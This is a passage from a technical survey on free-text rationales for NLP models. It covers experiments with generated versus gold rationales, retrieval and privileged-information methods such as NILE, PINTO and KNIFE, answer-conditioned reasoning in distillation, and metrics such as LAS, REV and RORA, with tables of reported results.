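A model can write a rationale for any new question, but most attempts to replace gold rationales with generated ones have lowered accuracy. Wiegreffe and colleagues trained a T5 model to read gold rationales and then gave it rationales from three sources. The table shows the accuracy gain, in percentage points, over a model that reads only the input.

| Source of the rationales | e-SNLI | CoS-E v1.0 | CoS-E v1.11 |
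|---|---|---|---|
| People (gold) | +7.77 | +21.26 | +19.09 |
| A model that writes only the rationale (I→R) | −1.63 | −12.11 | −12.77 |
| A model that writes the answer and the rationale (I→OR) | −0.86 | −6.21 | −6.06 |

On v1.11, the ordinary model scored 61.75%. With rationales from the self-rationalizing model, the reading model scored 55.69%, almost the same as the self-rationalizing model's own answers (55.61%). One would expect this if the reading model mostly adopted the answer each rationale supported. As Wiegreffe and colleagues point out, a negative gain can therefore reflect wrong answers as well as poor rationales.

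A short calculation shows why a model trained on gold rationales trusts them so much. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an answer after reading a rationale is proportional to a product:

p(O | I, R) ∝ p(O | I) × p(R | I, O)

The last factor is the probability that someone would write this rationale if O were the correct answer. A model that trains on gold rationales learns this factor from people who knew the answer. Suppose the model gives "indigestion" a probability of 20% from the hamburger question alone, and then reads that greasy food upsets the stomach. If workers were 50 times as likely to write this when "indigestion" was correct as when another choice was, the probability rises to about 93%. That increase is reasonable if a worker wrote the sentence. The sentence is much weaker evidence if it came from a model that did not know the answer, but the reading model has not been trained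 to give it less weight.

Sun and colleagues tried to fix this on the five-choice questions by training the reading model on generated rationales too, as CAGE does. They trained one T5 model to write rationales from CoS-E, used it to write new ones for all the questions, and trained a second model on these. With generated rationales at inference, the second model scored 43.90%, about 13 points below the model that used no rationales. The version based on ECQA scored 44.64%.

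The problem seems to lie in the rationales available at inference. Sun and colleagues instead suspect that generated rationales add too much noise to training, but models trained on them scored 76.74% and 93.37% when given gold rationales at inference, so they had learned to use rationales well. The model that generated the rationales had been trained on the gold rationales for the training questions and could partly reproduce them, but it had not seen gold rationales for new questions. The generated rationales used in training were therefore probably much better than those used at inference.

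Generated rationales can help when the model that produces them is better at the task than the one that takes them as input. *Identifying Self-Disclosures of Use, Misuse and Addiction in Community-based Social Media Posts* (2023) describes a system that sorts posts about opioids into six categories, such as misuse and recovery. Its rationales are mostly passages from the posts, so they are closer to extractive rationales than to free text. The table shows accuracy on 442 expert-labeled posts. T5-11B produced the generated rationales for both models.

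| Rationale at inference | T5-11B | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| None (model trained without rationales) | 71.4 | 67.6 |
| Gold | 76.6 | 73.8 |
| Generated | 70.3 | 70.3 |
| Random sentence from the post | 69.6 | 65.8 |

Rationales from T5-11B did not help T5-11B, but they raised the accuracy of DeBERTa, a weaker classifier, by 2.7 points. The rationales may have contained some of T5-11B's judgement about the post. If so, a user could get a slightly better result by running T5-11B alone.

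### Practice with imperfect rationales

Kunz, Jirénius and colleagues (2022), in *Human Ratings Do Not Reflect Downstream Utility*, tested a partial remedy. They trained BERT with gold rationales as input, then trained it further on generated ones so that it could learn how much to rely on them. The generated rationales came from two versions of GPT-2, one that wrote only rationales and one that also predicted the label. For ECQA, BERT scored each answer choice separately, together with a rationale for or against it, and the best-scoring choice became the answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

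| Rationales in BERT's training | Rationales at inference | ECQA | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 33.8 | 89.8 |
| Gold | Gold | 94.5 | 99.3 |
| Gold | From the rationale-only model | 25.3 | 84.4 |
| Gold, then generated | From the rationale-only model | 46.0 | 86.6 |
| Gold | From the model that also predicts labels | 23.1 | 84.3 |
| Gold, then generated | From the model that also predicts labels | 46.8 | 86.3 |

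On ECQA, a model trained only on gold rationales did little better than the 20% expected by chance when it received generated ones. Further training roughly doubled its accuracy and took it above the baseline, but that baseline was weak. In Rajani and colleagues' experiment, BERT correctly answered 56.7% of the test questions in the same five-choice task without rationales. Kunz and colleagues acknowledge that their models fall short of the best results at the time. On e-SNLI, where the baseline was strong, further training recovered only part of the loss.

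The extra training does seem to teach the model to distinguish somewhat between good and bad rationales. In another test, BERT trained only on rationales from the rationale-only model scored 40.6% with such rationales at inference and 52.2% with gold ones, so it could use better information from a source it had never seen. Its score was still far below the 94.5% of the model trained on gold rationales.

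Kunz and colleagues also checked whether people could tell which rationales would be useful. Three of the researchers rated rationales for 200 examples from each dataset. For ECQA, they found a valid line of reasoning in 28.5% of the rationales from the rationale-only model and in 10.7% of those from the model that also predicted labels. BERT did about equally well with both, at 46.0% and 46.8%.

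Kunz and colleagues' explanation, which they did not test, is that false statements can still contain helpful words. In one example, BERT had to judge "painful memories" as an answer to how an archaeologist felt on seeing artifacts that he knew were fake. The rationale-only model wrote, "Painful memories is not a feeling", which is sensible but adds nothing new. The other model wrote that a person "in fear of being embarrassed is called a bad person". This is nonsense, but "embarrassed" might hint at a better answer.

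This comparison does not fully support the title of their paper. The comparison covers only two writing models, and the gold rationales, which raters judged the most valid (49.0%), were also by far the most useful. Ratings may therefore still separate very good rationales from poor ones, even if they cannot rank two poor sources by usefulness.

### Reasoning written with the answer in view

The same mismatch affects the training of current reasoning models, which write out long solutions before they answer. When a model can't find a correct solution to a training problem, developers often show it the answer, ask for reasoning that leads there, and fine-tune a model on the result. The rationale is now a training target rather than an input, but its writer still saw the answer, which the trained model won't see in use. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought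 Generation* (2026) describes this as a gap between P(R | Q, A), the distribution of reasoning R given both the question Q and the answer A, and P(R | Q), the distribution given only the question. Telling the model that wrote the reasoning not to use the answer did not solve the problem, because the answer still influenced what it wrote.

*Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) isolates the effect by having one model write solutions to the same problems with and without the correct answer in view, then keeping only those that ended correctly. Training on solutions written with the answer in view gave much worse results. Qwen3-8B scored 16.2 points lower on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, according to Xu's summary in *A Cost That Practice Accuracy Hides* (2026). The drop was only about one point when the answer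 was visible but the instructions did not ask the model to reach it. Most of the harm therefore came from asking the model to reason towards a known answer, not from showing it the answer.

A test on familiar kinds of questions can miss such damage. Xu taught a two-billion-parameter model invented rules for a fictional battery. To create training examples, the model answered practice questions when given either a sheet of the rules or the sheet and a worked solution. Xu kept the correct answers and fine-tuned the model on them without the sheet or the solution. On questions like those in training but with new values, both versions scored 87.5%. On questions that required applying a rule twice in a row, the version trained on answers produced with the sheet alone scored 58.3%, and the other scored 23.6%.

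The examples written with a worked solution were also shorter, so the model had less text to learn from. In a separate test, the gap was 24.3 points after six passes through each training set, and four more passes through the shorter examples reduced it to 16.3 points. When the test was repeated with newly written examples, the gap after the extra passes was 6.2 points, which is within the margin of error.

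## Early substitutes for the missing rationale

A model that reads gold rationales needs a person to write one for every new question. Between 2020 and 2022, researchers looked for ways to keep some of the benefit without having people write new rationales. Some built systems that write a separate rationale for each possible answer. Others had a model look up human-written rationales for similar examples, or tried to store the content of the training rationales in the model's parameters.

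### One rationale for each possible answer

A system that writes one rationale per question, as CAGE does, leans towards one answer early, and the model that reads the rationale has no others to compare it with. The system in *NILE* avoids this early decision by writing a rationale for every label before choosing a label.

It has three generators, one each for entailment, contradiction and neutral. Each is a copy of GPT-2 with about 345 million parameters, trained only on the e-SNLI pairs with its label and their gold rationales. At inference, all three receive the new premise and hypothesis, and each generates a rationale for its own label, whether or not that label fits.

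In one test pair, the premise describes a child reaching up to touch the propeller of a parked plane, and the hypothesis is that a child is playing with a ball. The correct label is contradiction. The generators produced these rationales (the last two paraphrased):

| Generator | Rationale |
|---|---|
| Entailment | "A propeller is a type of ball." |
| Contradiction | Nobody can play with a ball and touch a plane's propeller at the same time. |
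| Neutral | Reaching for a propeller does not mean that the child is playing with a ball. |

The entailment generator was trained only on pairs in which the hypothesis followed from the premise, so for this pair it wrote a false statement that would make the hypothesis follow. A second model, the scorer, can use that error. It is a version of RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, and it reads the premise and hypothesis together with one rationale at a time. In the simplest design, it scores each rationale, and the label whose rationale scores highest becomes the answer.

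Another design gives each rationale two scores, one for evidence in favour of its label and one for evidence against it. The propeller sentence can then count towards contradiction:

contradiction score = log(exp(evidence for contradiction) + exp(evidence against entailment))

The entailment score is defined the same way, with the roles reversed. The neutral score uses only the evidence for neutral, because evidence against neutral doesn't indicate which of the other two labels is right.

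Neutral rationales often contain phrases such as "does not mean", so the scorer could identify the label a rationale supports from such phrases alone, then judge the two sentences without considering what the rationale says. To discourage this shortcut, the researchers added training examples in which a sentence pair's own rationale had to score higher than rationales for the same label taken from other pairs.

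They then tested the scorer by replacing each rationale with a random one for the same label. Without the extra training, the accuracy of the simplest design fell only from 91.6% to 88.1%, so its predictions had mostly not depended on the rationale's content. With the extra training, accuracy fell from 91.3% to 35.3%, close to the one-third expected from guessing. The scorer had learned to require a rationale that fits the pair, although it might judge fit partly by whether both mention the same things.

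The table compares accuracy on SNLI and, without further training, on MultiNLI. All the systems use the same kinds of generator and scorer.

| What the final model reads | SNLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|
| The two sentences only | 91.5 | 79.3 |
| The two sentences and three rationales, simplest design | 90.7 | 72.9 |
| The two sentences and three rationales, with evidence for and against | 90.9 | 72.9 |
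| Three rationales only (best version) | 88.1 | 61.3 |
| One rationale only | 86.2 | 56.1 |

The system was more accurate with three rationales than with one, but a model that read no rationales was the most accurate, by more than six points on MultiNLI. The system's advantage was that its answer demonstrably depended on the rationales.

The design suits tasks with few labels, because each label needs its own generator and enough gold rationales to train it. Natural language inference needs three generators, which is manageable. TACRED, a dataset for naming the relation between two people or organisations in a sentence, would need 42, one for each label. CommonsenseQA has no fixed labels, since every question has its own answer choices.

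Hase and colleagues avoided this with a design called ST-RA. For each answer choice, a T5 model reads the question and that choice and writes a rationale for it. A second T5 model then scores each choice with its rationale, so the system decides only after the rationales are written. ST-RA was no more accurate than a T5 model that never reads a rationale. Both answered 68.84% of the questions correctly on CoS-E v1.0. On e-SNLI, with a tenth of the training data, ST-RA scored 87.69% and the model without rationales scored 88.14%.

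### A prompted model as the writer

These results may have occurred because the generators were trained on a few thousand uneven human rationales, or on short sentences about image captions. In *PINTO*, Wang, Chan and colleagues (2022) also generated one rationale per choice, but did not train the generator. They prompted GPT-NeoX, a language model with 20 billion parameters, with seven examples they had annotated by hand. For each choice, GPT-NeoX received the new question with that choice filled in as the answer, then generated a reason.

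T5-Base then took the question, the choices and one rationale at a time as input, and scored the corresponding choice. Both training and inference used generated rationales, so the model did not learn to rely on gold-quality ones. The method assumes that GPT-NeoX can produce accurate knowledge more easily for a correct choice than for a wrong one.

Wang and colleagues also trained T5-Base to be less confident when a rationale was missing or damaged. In each training step, they either hid the rationales or replaced 30% of their words with random ones, and softened the target for the damaged version:

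softened target = (1 − ε) × correct answer + ε × equal probability for every choice

With five choices and ε = 0.2, for example, the target for the correct choice drops from 1 to 0.84, and each wrong choice gets 0.04. These targets penalize a model that answers with full confidence from the question alone.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers. StrategyQA consists of yes-or-no questions that require several facts, and OpenBookQA and QASC consist of science questions. The last column shows GPT-NeoX's score when it wrote a reason and then answered the question itself.

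| Dataset | T5-Base, no rationales | T5-Base, rationales and ordinary training | PINTO | GPT-NeoX alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 58.68 | 59.48 | 61.67 | 38.41 |
| StrategyQA | 58.12 | 57.11 | 60.87 | 55.31 |
| OpenBookQA | 55.85 | 56.65 | 58.85 | 33.80 |
| QASC | 35.58 | 37.50 | 37.82 | 32.61 |

PINTO gained between two and three points on each dataset. On three of the four, most of the gain came from training with damaged rationales. PINTO also helped on unfamiliar data. A model trained on CommonsenseQA scored 34.90% on OpenBookQA with PINTO and 32.05% without rationales.

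GPT-NeoX performed worse on every task than the small model it helped. In the earlier experiment on posts about opioids, though, generated rationales helped a classifier only when it was weaker than the model that wrote them. The difference may arise because GPT-NeoX wrote about every answer choice, so it only had to provide information about each one, without picking an answer.

It is less clear that prompting a large model beats training one on human rationales. Wang and colleagues reran the *NILE* approach using a three-billion-parameter T5 to write the rationales. It scored 57.60% on CommonsenseQA and 57.31% on StrategyQA, lower on both than the model without rationales. The rerun did not use damaged rationales, so it should be compared with the column for ordinary training, which did not use them either. There, GPT-NeoX was about two points better on CommonsenseQA and no better on StrategyQA.

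PINTO also requires a lot of computation, because a 20-billion-parameter model must write five rationales for each CommonsenseQA question. GPT-3, which is much larger, scored 73.50% on the same dataset when prompted to reason and answer by itself, so anyone who could use such a model had little reason to pass its rationales to a small one.

### Rationales as hidden variables

A system can also reuse rationales that people have written. This works only if the reason for one answer also applies to other examples, as a general rule does. In one TACRED sentence, a person "is married to" another, and the annotator's rationale is that this phrase appears between the two names, which have no more than four words between them. The same rule identifies married couples in many other sentences.

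*Towards Interpretable Natural Language Understanding with Explanations as Latent Variables* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2020) used between 70 and 203 such rationales for each of four datasets, alongside thousands of examples with labels only. It treated the rationale as a latent variable, which means that every example is assumed to have one, though it is usually unobserved. The probability of a label is then its average probability across possible rationales, weighted by how probable each rationale is.

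Nobody can average over every possible sentence, so they alternated between training two models:

1. A generator reads a sentence and its correct label and writes a rationale. If a human rationale exists, the generator learns to reproduce it. Otherwise, training favours rationales that help the second model predict the correct label.
2. A classifier based on BERT learns to predict the label from the sentence, the generator's rationales and some human rationales retrieved from similar sentences.

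The generator requires the label as input, so it can't be used on a new sentence until the classifier has made a prediction. At inference, the system retrieves the ten rationales whose original sentences are most similar to the new one. The classifier processes the new sentence with each rationale and averages the results before choosing a label.

The table gives F1 scores. SemEval is another dataset of relations, and the last two contain opinions from customer reviews.

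| Dataset | Human rationales | BERT alone | Classifier with retrieved rationales only | Both models trained in turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemEval | 203 | 78.3 | 80.2 | 80.7 |
| TACRED | 139 | 64.7 | 65.4 | 65.9 |
| Restaurant reviews | 75 | 75.4 | 76.2 | 77.8 |
| Laptop reviews | 70 | 72.4 | 74.1 | 75.2 |

The content of the rationales mattered. When Zhou and colleagues replaced 80% of the rationales' words with random ones, the score on restaurant reviews fell to 73.2, below the score of BERT alone.

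The gains were much larger when labels were scarce. Zhou and colleagues kept the labels of only 107 restaurant reviews. Their system labelled the remaining reviews when its confidence was high, generated rationales for them and trained on the result. It scored 59.5, compared with 47.2 for the same kind of self-training without rationales. On laptop reviews, with 135 labels, the scores were 63.6 and 42.3.

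Hase and Bansal object that during training the classifier could use the rationale for the same example it was labelling. That rationale may give away the label, so the classifier learns to rely on information that new examples lack. Human rationales cover only about 3% of the SemEval training examples, but the generator produces rationales for the rest using their correct labels, so labels could leak in many more examples.

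When Hase and Bansal repeated the retrieval-only version without letting any example retrieve its own rationale, the gains disappeared. Accuracy was 76.46% on SemEval and 87.99% on TACRED, compared with 76.94% and 88.29% without rationales. This does not prove that leakage produced the original gains, because they used RoBERTa instead of BERT, and a stronger model may have less to learn from such rules. The leak in the retrieval-only version also affects only the few examples that have human rationales.

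### Learning which rationales to look up

Hase and Bansal's own system also learns how to search. It compares the new input x with every rationale in the training data and keeps the few that match best. For each retrieved rationale e, a classifier estimates the probability of the answer y, and the system combines these estimates:

p(y | x) = Σ p(y | x, e) × p(e | x)

The weight p(e | x) is proportional to exp(f(e) · f(x)), where f is a model that turns a text into a list of numbers, so rationales that resemble the input get more weight. Suppose the system retrieves two rationales with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. If the classifier gives an answer a probability of 0.9 after reading the first and 0.4 after reading the second, the combined probability is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80. Training adjusts both f and the classifier, so a rationale that leads to correct answers gains weight for similar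 inputs. In practice, the classifier can read several rationales at once, in which case each e is a small group of rationales.

The system never retrieves an example's own rationale during training. This removes a source of label leakage and makes training match inference, when only other examples' rationales are available.

To find out when retrieval can work, Hase and Bansal invented a counting task whose inputs are sequences of 20 numbers. The first number in each sequence, the index, stands for two pairs of numbers, and the second number, which is 1 or 2, selects one of the pairs. The label is 1 if the selected pair's first number appears more often in the sequence than its second, and 0 otherwise. The rationale lists the index and both pairs.

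One sequence begins with 962 and 1, and its rationale is (962, 80, 40, 17, 27). The 1 selects the first pair, 80 and 40. The sequence contains two 80s and one 40, so the label is 1. If the second number had been 2, the label would have depended on the seven 17s and two 27s, and would also have been 1. In half of the sequences, the two pairs lead to different labels, so a model that counts the wrong pair will often be wrong.

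Nothing in the sequence shows that 962 stands for these four numbers. The training data has 5,000 sequences with 500 different indexes, so a model without rationales has to learn what each index stands for from ten labelled examples. RoBERTa's accuracy was below 65%. With retrieval, the system could find the rationale of another sequence that began with 962, and its accuracy rose above 95%. Even with ten times as many training sequences, RoBERTa reached only 87.11% without rationales.

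Small changes to the task could undo this success. When Hase and Bansal removed the index from the sequences, accuracy fell from 98.6% to 54.7%, because the system could no longer match each rationale to its sequence. Training also failed if the search model and the classifier started learning at the same time.

In another test, the rationale named only the two numbers to count. A person would probably find this form clearer, but models given these rationales reached only about 75%. Hase and Bansal suggest that nothing leads a model to treat two extra numbers at the end of a sequence as an instruction.

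On real data, retrieval made no significant difference. The table shows accuracy with the full training sets.

| Dataset | RoBERTa alone | With retrieved rationales |
|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 91.06 | 91.41 |
| SemEval | 76.94 | 76.91 |
| TACRED | 88.29 | 88.59 |

More labels did help. Doubling the TACRED training data from 5,000 to 10,000 examples raised RoBERTa's accuracy by 1.28 points.

From the counting task, Hase and Bansal infer six conditions for retrieval to succeed:

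1. The model can work out useful hidden information better from the input and the rationale than from the input alone.
2. Some feature that is easy to compute links an input to the right rationales.
3. Rationales written for some examples are relevant to others.
4. The classifier knows, or can learn, how to interpret the rationales.
5. The classifier is good enough before the search model starts training.
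6. The search model is good enough before the classifier starts training.

Hase and Bansal conclude that the real datasets fail to meet at least one condition, but their experiments do not identify which. For e-SNLI, the first condition is a likely candidate, since one of the rationales is "Not all babies are blonde", which probably gives RoBERTa no new information. For SemEval and TACRED, the problem may be the third condition. They had 203 rationales for SemEval's 19 labels and 169 for TACRED's 42, or about eleven and four per label, so many sentences may have had no relevant rationale to retrieve.

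### Storing the rationale in the parameters

Every method so far gives the model some rationale to read at inference. An older idea in machine learning, which the statistician Vladimir Vapnik called privileged information, removes this requirement. Ordinary training examples are pairs (x, y) of an input and an answer. Privileged information adds x*, which is available in training but not at inference, so each example becomes a triple (x, x*, y). For example, a model learning to diagnose a disease from scans could train with the reports doctors later wrote about them, even though a new scan has no report yet. Gold rationales can serve as x* because they too are available only in training.

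*KNIFE* (Chan, Zeng and colleagues, 2022) applied the idea to free-text rationales by training two T5 models, a teacher and a student. The teacher receives the question and the gold rationale and learns to predict the answer. The student receives only the question and learns to reproduce the teacher's hidden states, the lists of numbers the teacher computes for each word. At inference, the student predicts answers without the teacher.

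The teacher has hidden states for the words of the rationale, but the student has nothing to match them with. Chan and colleagues therefore prevented the part of the teacher that produces the answer from using those states. It can use only the states of the question's words, so any information from the rationale has to pass into these first. The student then minimizes:

loss = average squared difference between the two models' states for the question's words + the same average for the words of the answer choices

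The student never trains on the correct answers directly. Adding the usual loss for them lowered its accuracy.

The table compares this method with three others. All the models read only the question at inference.

| Training method | OpenBookQA, T5-Base | OpenBookQA, T5-Large | StrategyQA, T5-Base | StrategyQA, T5-Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 57.93 | 65.60 | 59.05 | 57.58 |
| Gold rationale as input | 53.73 | 61.27 | 49.97 | 53.24 |
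| Gold rationale as target, before the answer | 55.53 | 61.87 | 58.65 | 63.66 |
| KNIFE | 61.53 | 68.73 | 60.45 | 63.79 |

KNIFE was the only rationale-based method to beat training on labels alone in all four cases. The second row shows the familiar dependence on rationales that are missing at inference, which KNIFE avoids. KNIFE gained 6.2 points on StrategyQA with T5-Large, but the simpler method of writing the rationale before the answer did almost as well there.

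The gains seem to come from the content of the rationales. When Chan and colleagues gave the teacher random words or rationales from other questions, the student did much worse. Rationales written by GPT-NeoX worked about as well as human ones, and T5-Base scored 61.53% on OpenBookQA with either.

KNIFE did not help on two other datasets. T5-Base scored 62.02% on ECQA with labels alone and 56.12% with KNIFE. On QuaRTz, it scored 68.20% with labels alone and 68.41% with KNIFE, a difference well within the variation between runs. Chan and colleagues read examples from all four datasets and concluded that the rationales in ECQA and QuaRTz mostly rephrase the question and answer, while those in OpenBookQA and StrategyQA add general knowledge.

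This explanation conflicts with other evidence. Crowd workers found background knowledge in most ECQA rationales, and QuaRTz's general statements raised T5's accuracy by more than ten points when the model could read them at inference. Label leakage is another possible explanation for ECQA. If the rationale gives away the answer, the teacher's hidden states may mainly record which choice is correct. Copying those states would not teach the student how to work out the answer from the question, so it would learn little more than it would from the label. Leakage would not explain QuaRTz, whose statements don't give away the answer. The student may struggle there because it has to recall the right principle for each new question, while the teacher is given the principle and only has to apply it.

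Researchers still train models with privileged information in 2026, though not always through hidden states. In Xu's experiment with the fictional battery, for example, the model had the rule sheet while it wrote its practice answers but not during the test.

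## Measuring what a rationale adds

The accuracy gain measures how much a rationale helps a model reach the correct answer. But a rationale that a model writes for its own prediction is meant to tell a reader something about that prediction, which may be wrong. Researchers have tried several measures of how well rationales do this, most of which fix a flaw in an earlier one.

### Why word overlap failed

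The earliest measure was BLEU, the overlap in word sequences with a gold rationale. Camburu and colleagues found that their answer-first network scored 22.40 on e-SNLI, almost the same as the 22.51 that people scored against one another, although only about a third of its rationales were correct. They concluded that BLEU was unreliable here and graded the rationales by hand instead. The best version of their pipeline scored 27.58, well above the human figure, but only about 64% of its rationales were correct.

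A wrong rationale can share nearly all its words with a correct one. In the hand-graded sample, one 20-word rationale was wrong because of a single word.

Hase and colleagues add a more basic objection. If the correct label is "entailment" but the model predicts "neutral", BLEU gives a higher score to a rationale for "entailment", because the human-written rationale supports that label. But a reader wants to know why the model chose "neutral".

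### Predicting the model's answer

Hase and colleagues turned instead to simulatability. An observer, called the simulator, tries to predict the model's output, first from the input alone and then with the rationale as well:

raw gain = simulator's accuracy with input and rationale − simulator's accuracy with input alone

Accuracy here means how often the simulator's prediction matches the model's own answer, whether or not that answer is correct. The simulator can be a person, but Hase and colleagues mostly used T5-Base, trained on the model's answers. During training they randomly hid either the input or the rationale, so that the same simulator could make predictions from both together or from either one alone.

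The raw gain rewards a rationale that just repeats the answer. To correct for this, Hase and colleagues first check whether each rationale leaks, which here means that it gives away the model's own answer. They compute the gain separately for leaking and non-leaking examples and take the plain average of the two. The result is leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS):

LAS = ½ × (average change in leaking examples + average change in non-leaking examples)

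The change for an example is +1 if the rationale turns a wrong prediction into a right one, −1 if it does the reverse, and 0 otherwise. Ten invented examples illustrate this.

| Example | Leaks? | Simulator right from the input alone? | Right with the rationale too? | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Yes | No | Yes | +1 each |
| 5–8 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0 each |
| 9 | No | Yes | No | −1 |
| 10 | No | No | No | 0 |

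The simulator is right on five of the ten examples without the rationales and eight with them, a raw gain of 30 points. The rationales raise its accuracy by 4/8, or 50 points, on the eight examples where they leak the answer, but lower it by 1/2, or 50 points, on the two where they don't. LAS is the average of these two changes, which is zero.

Averaging the groups equally stops the larger one from dominating, but it gives each example in a small group a lot of weight. If the simulator had still been correct on example 9, LAS would have risen from 0 to 25. This matters most for e-SNLI, where nearly all the human rationales leak.

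### What the adjusted score found

Hase and colleagues scored rationales written by humans and by four T5 designs. ST-RA writes a rationale for every answer choice before it picks an answer. ST-RE follows CAGE and writes one rationale, then uses it with the question to answer. The other two are single models trained jointly on answers and rationales. MT-RA writes a rationale for the answer it has chosen, while MT-RE writes one from the question alone. The table gives LAS with 95% confidence intervals, and the simulator's accuracy when it has both the question and the rationale.

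| Source of the rationales | LAS, CoS-E v1.0 | Simulator accuracy, CoS-E v1.0 | LAS, e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 14.73 ± 3.84 | 90.11 | 4.31 ± 1.97 |
| ST-RA | 10.32 ± 3.39 | 88.53 | 6.74 ± 4.53 |
| ST-RE | 3.76 ± 1.83 | 82.21 | 0.55 ± 0.87 |
| MT-RA | −1.31 ± 4.04 | 92.31 | 4.34 ± 4.12 |
| MT-RE | −7.07 ± 3.59 | 81.05 | −15.83 ± 1.81 |

Adjusting for leakage changes the ranking on the commonsense questions. With its rationales, MT-RA's answers were easier to predict than any others, including the human ones, but about 86% of those rationales leaked the answer, and its LAS was indistinguishable from zero. ST-RA came close to the human score, though Hase and colleagues stress that this makes its rationales similar to human ones only in their effect on the simulator. MT-RE did badly because its non-leaking rationales tended to mislead the simulator, as one would expect from a model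 that generates rationales without conditioning on its answer.

BLEU scores would not have revealed most of this. On CoS-E, ST-RE and ST-RA had nearly the same BLEU (7.12 and 7.14), but their LAS differed by more than six points.

Hase and colleagues also tried to train models to score higher on LAS. They rewarded a model when the simulator could predict its answer from the question and the rationale, and penalized it when the rationale alone was enough. The share of MT-RA's CoS-E rationales that leaked fell from 85.58% to 75.21%. LAS rose in three of the four comparisons that used their more stable training method, but only MT-RE's rise on e-SNLI, from −15.83 to −10.08, was statistically significant.

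### How well the score agrees with people

Because the T5 simulator stands in for a human reader, three of the researchers tested it by doing its task themselves on the 600 rationales from the leakage comparison described earlier. Their leakage judgements had a rank correlation of 0.53 with the simulator's, and their example-level scores had a correlation of 0.29.

Of the 159 rationales that helped the T5 simulator, only 50 also helped the human simulator. Another 104 made no difference to the human, often because the person could already predict the answer from the input. Of the 85 that misled T5, 23 misled the person. LAS is therefore a poor guide to any single rationale, though it may still distinguish between sources of rationales when averaged over thousands.

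Hase and colleagues also collected 902 ratings from crowd workers, who scored rationales from people and from the four designs on a five-point scale without knowing their source. The ratings followed leakage most closely and did not follow LAS. On the commonsense questions, rationales that gave away the answer averaged 2.58 and the others 2.44, and on e-SNLI the averages were 3.21 and 3.02. The differences are small but statistically clear. A good reason often points to its answer, so the raters were not necessarily mistaken, but their ratings can't show whether a rationale does more than point to the answer. Kunz and colleagues similarly found that ratings failed to rank two weak sources by usefulness.

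### Testing the measures themselves

In *FRAME*, Chan and colleagues asked how anyone could tell whether a simulatability measure works, since nobody knows the true quality of an arbitrary rationale. They found one case with a known result. If the "rationale" is simply the model's predicted answer, it should make that answer as predictable as possible. From this they derived three requirements:

1. The predicted answer, used as a rationale, should score higher than any other rationale.
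2. Its score should fall when its meaning changes, but not when only its wording does.
3. Its score should stay the same however accurate the model is.

None of the existing measures met all three requirements. Chan and colleagues attribute this to pretraining, the general language learning that simulators such as T5 go through first. A pretrained simulator can already predict so much from the input that even giving it the answer adds little. On e-SNLI, it gained only 9.10 points from the answer, while a simulator with the same design but no pretraining gained 54.77. The pretrained simulator's gain also differed by about 33 points between questions the model got right and those it got wrong, compared with less than two points for the simulator without pretraining. On the second requirement, a pretrained simulator trained on the correct labels did best overall.

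Five people then took the simulator's role on 50 CoS-E questions. To imitate the lack of pretraining, Chan and colleagues shifted every letter of the text one place in the alphabet ("hello" became "ifmmp"), so the annotators could rely only on patterns. Seeing the enciphered answer raised their accuracy by 71.6 points, compared with 51.6 points for the answer in plain English.

The repair has serious drawbacks. A simulator that has never learned a language can match the words of an answer, but it can't use the fact that air escapes from a ball with a hole. Under the first requirement, a rationale that only repeats the answer also gets the top score, although LAS was designed to discount such repetition. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that a repeated answer reveals very little about the reasoning behind it and recommend that future work look beyond this family of measures.

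### Measuring new information

Two later measures try to count only what a rationale adds to the question and its answer. Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, start from a vacuous rationale, which turns the question and answer into a statement. For the question of where to keep mushrooms fresh, it is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." They train one T5 model to predict the answer from this restatement and another to predict it from the restatement and the real rationale, then compare the two:

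REV = log p(answer | restatement, rationale) − log p(answer | restatement)

If the probability of "refrigerator" is 0.6 given the restatement and 0.9 once the rationale is added, REV is ln(0.9/0.6), or about 0.41. A rationale that only repeats the restatement scores about zero, and one that supports a different answer scores below zero.

On ECQA, both LAS and the plain accuracy gain gave vacuous rationales high scores, while REV gave them low ones. Crowd workers judged how much information four kinds of rationale added for 230 questions. They ranked the gold rationales first, followed by those a model wrote for the correct answer, those from an answer-first model and those from a rationale-first model. REV produced the same order, while the two older measures reversed the last two.

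Average REV for human-written (gold) rationales was 1.39 on QuaRTz, 0.79 on ECQA, 0.24 on CoS-E v1.11 and 0.08 on e-SNLI. The first three are commonsense datasets, and their order agrees with what readers found in them. On CoS-E, a model that was shown the correct answer wrote rationales that scored higher (0.41) than the human ones.

The e-SNLI score of 0.08 is harder to interpret. Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) point out in *RORA* that REV fails when the restatement gives away the answer, because the probability is then already close to 1 and can barely rise. For e-SNLI, the restatements paraphrase sentences such as "premise implies hypothesis", which nearly always identify the label. The low score may reflect these restatements as much as the workers' repetitive phrasing.

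Jiang and colleagues instead try to remove the leak from the rationale:

1. A small, weak model learns to guess the answer from the rationale alone. It is too simple to follow an argument, so the words it relies on are probably the ones that leak.
2. A T5 model rewrites those words to suit each possible answer in turn, and leaves the rest of the rationale alone. The correct answer attached to the example stays the same.
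3. An evaluator trains on all the versions, with a penalty that pushes it to predict equally well from each. Words that change from version to version become useless to it.

The score is the average increase in the log-probability of the correct answer when an evaluator model reads both the question and the rationale, compared with a model that reads only the question.

They tested the measures on StrategyQA with rationales of known quality. For the question whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse, the gold rationale is that he is a person, horses are bigger than people and people can ride horses. The leaky one is only a statement that the answer is true. A good measure should give similar scores in the first two columns of the table and much lower scores in the last two.

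| Measure | Gold | Gold plus the answer | Restatement | The answer alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy gain | 0.138 | 0.406 | 0.376 | 0.406 |
| LAS | 0.024 | undefined | 0.131 | undefined |
| REV | −0.038 | 0.145 | −0.005 | 0.147 |
| RORA | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.043 | 0.038 |

Only RORA shows the intended pattern. LAS is undefined in two columns because every rationale there leaks, leaving no non-leaking group to average. The scales differ between rows, so values can be compared only within a row.

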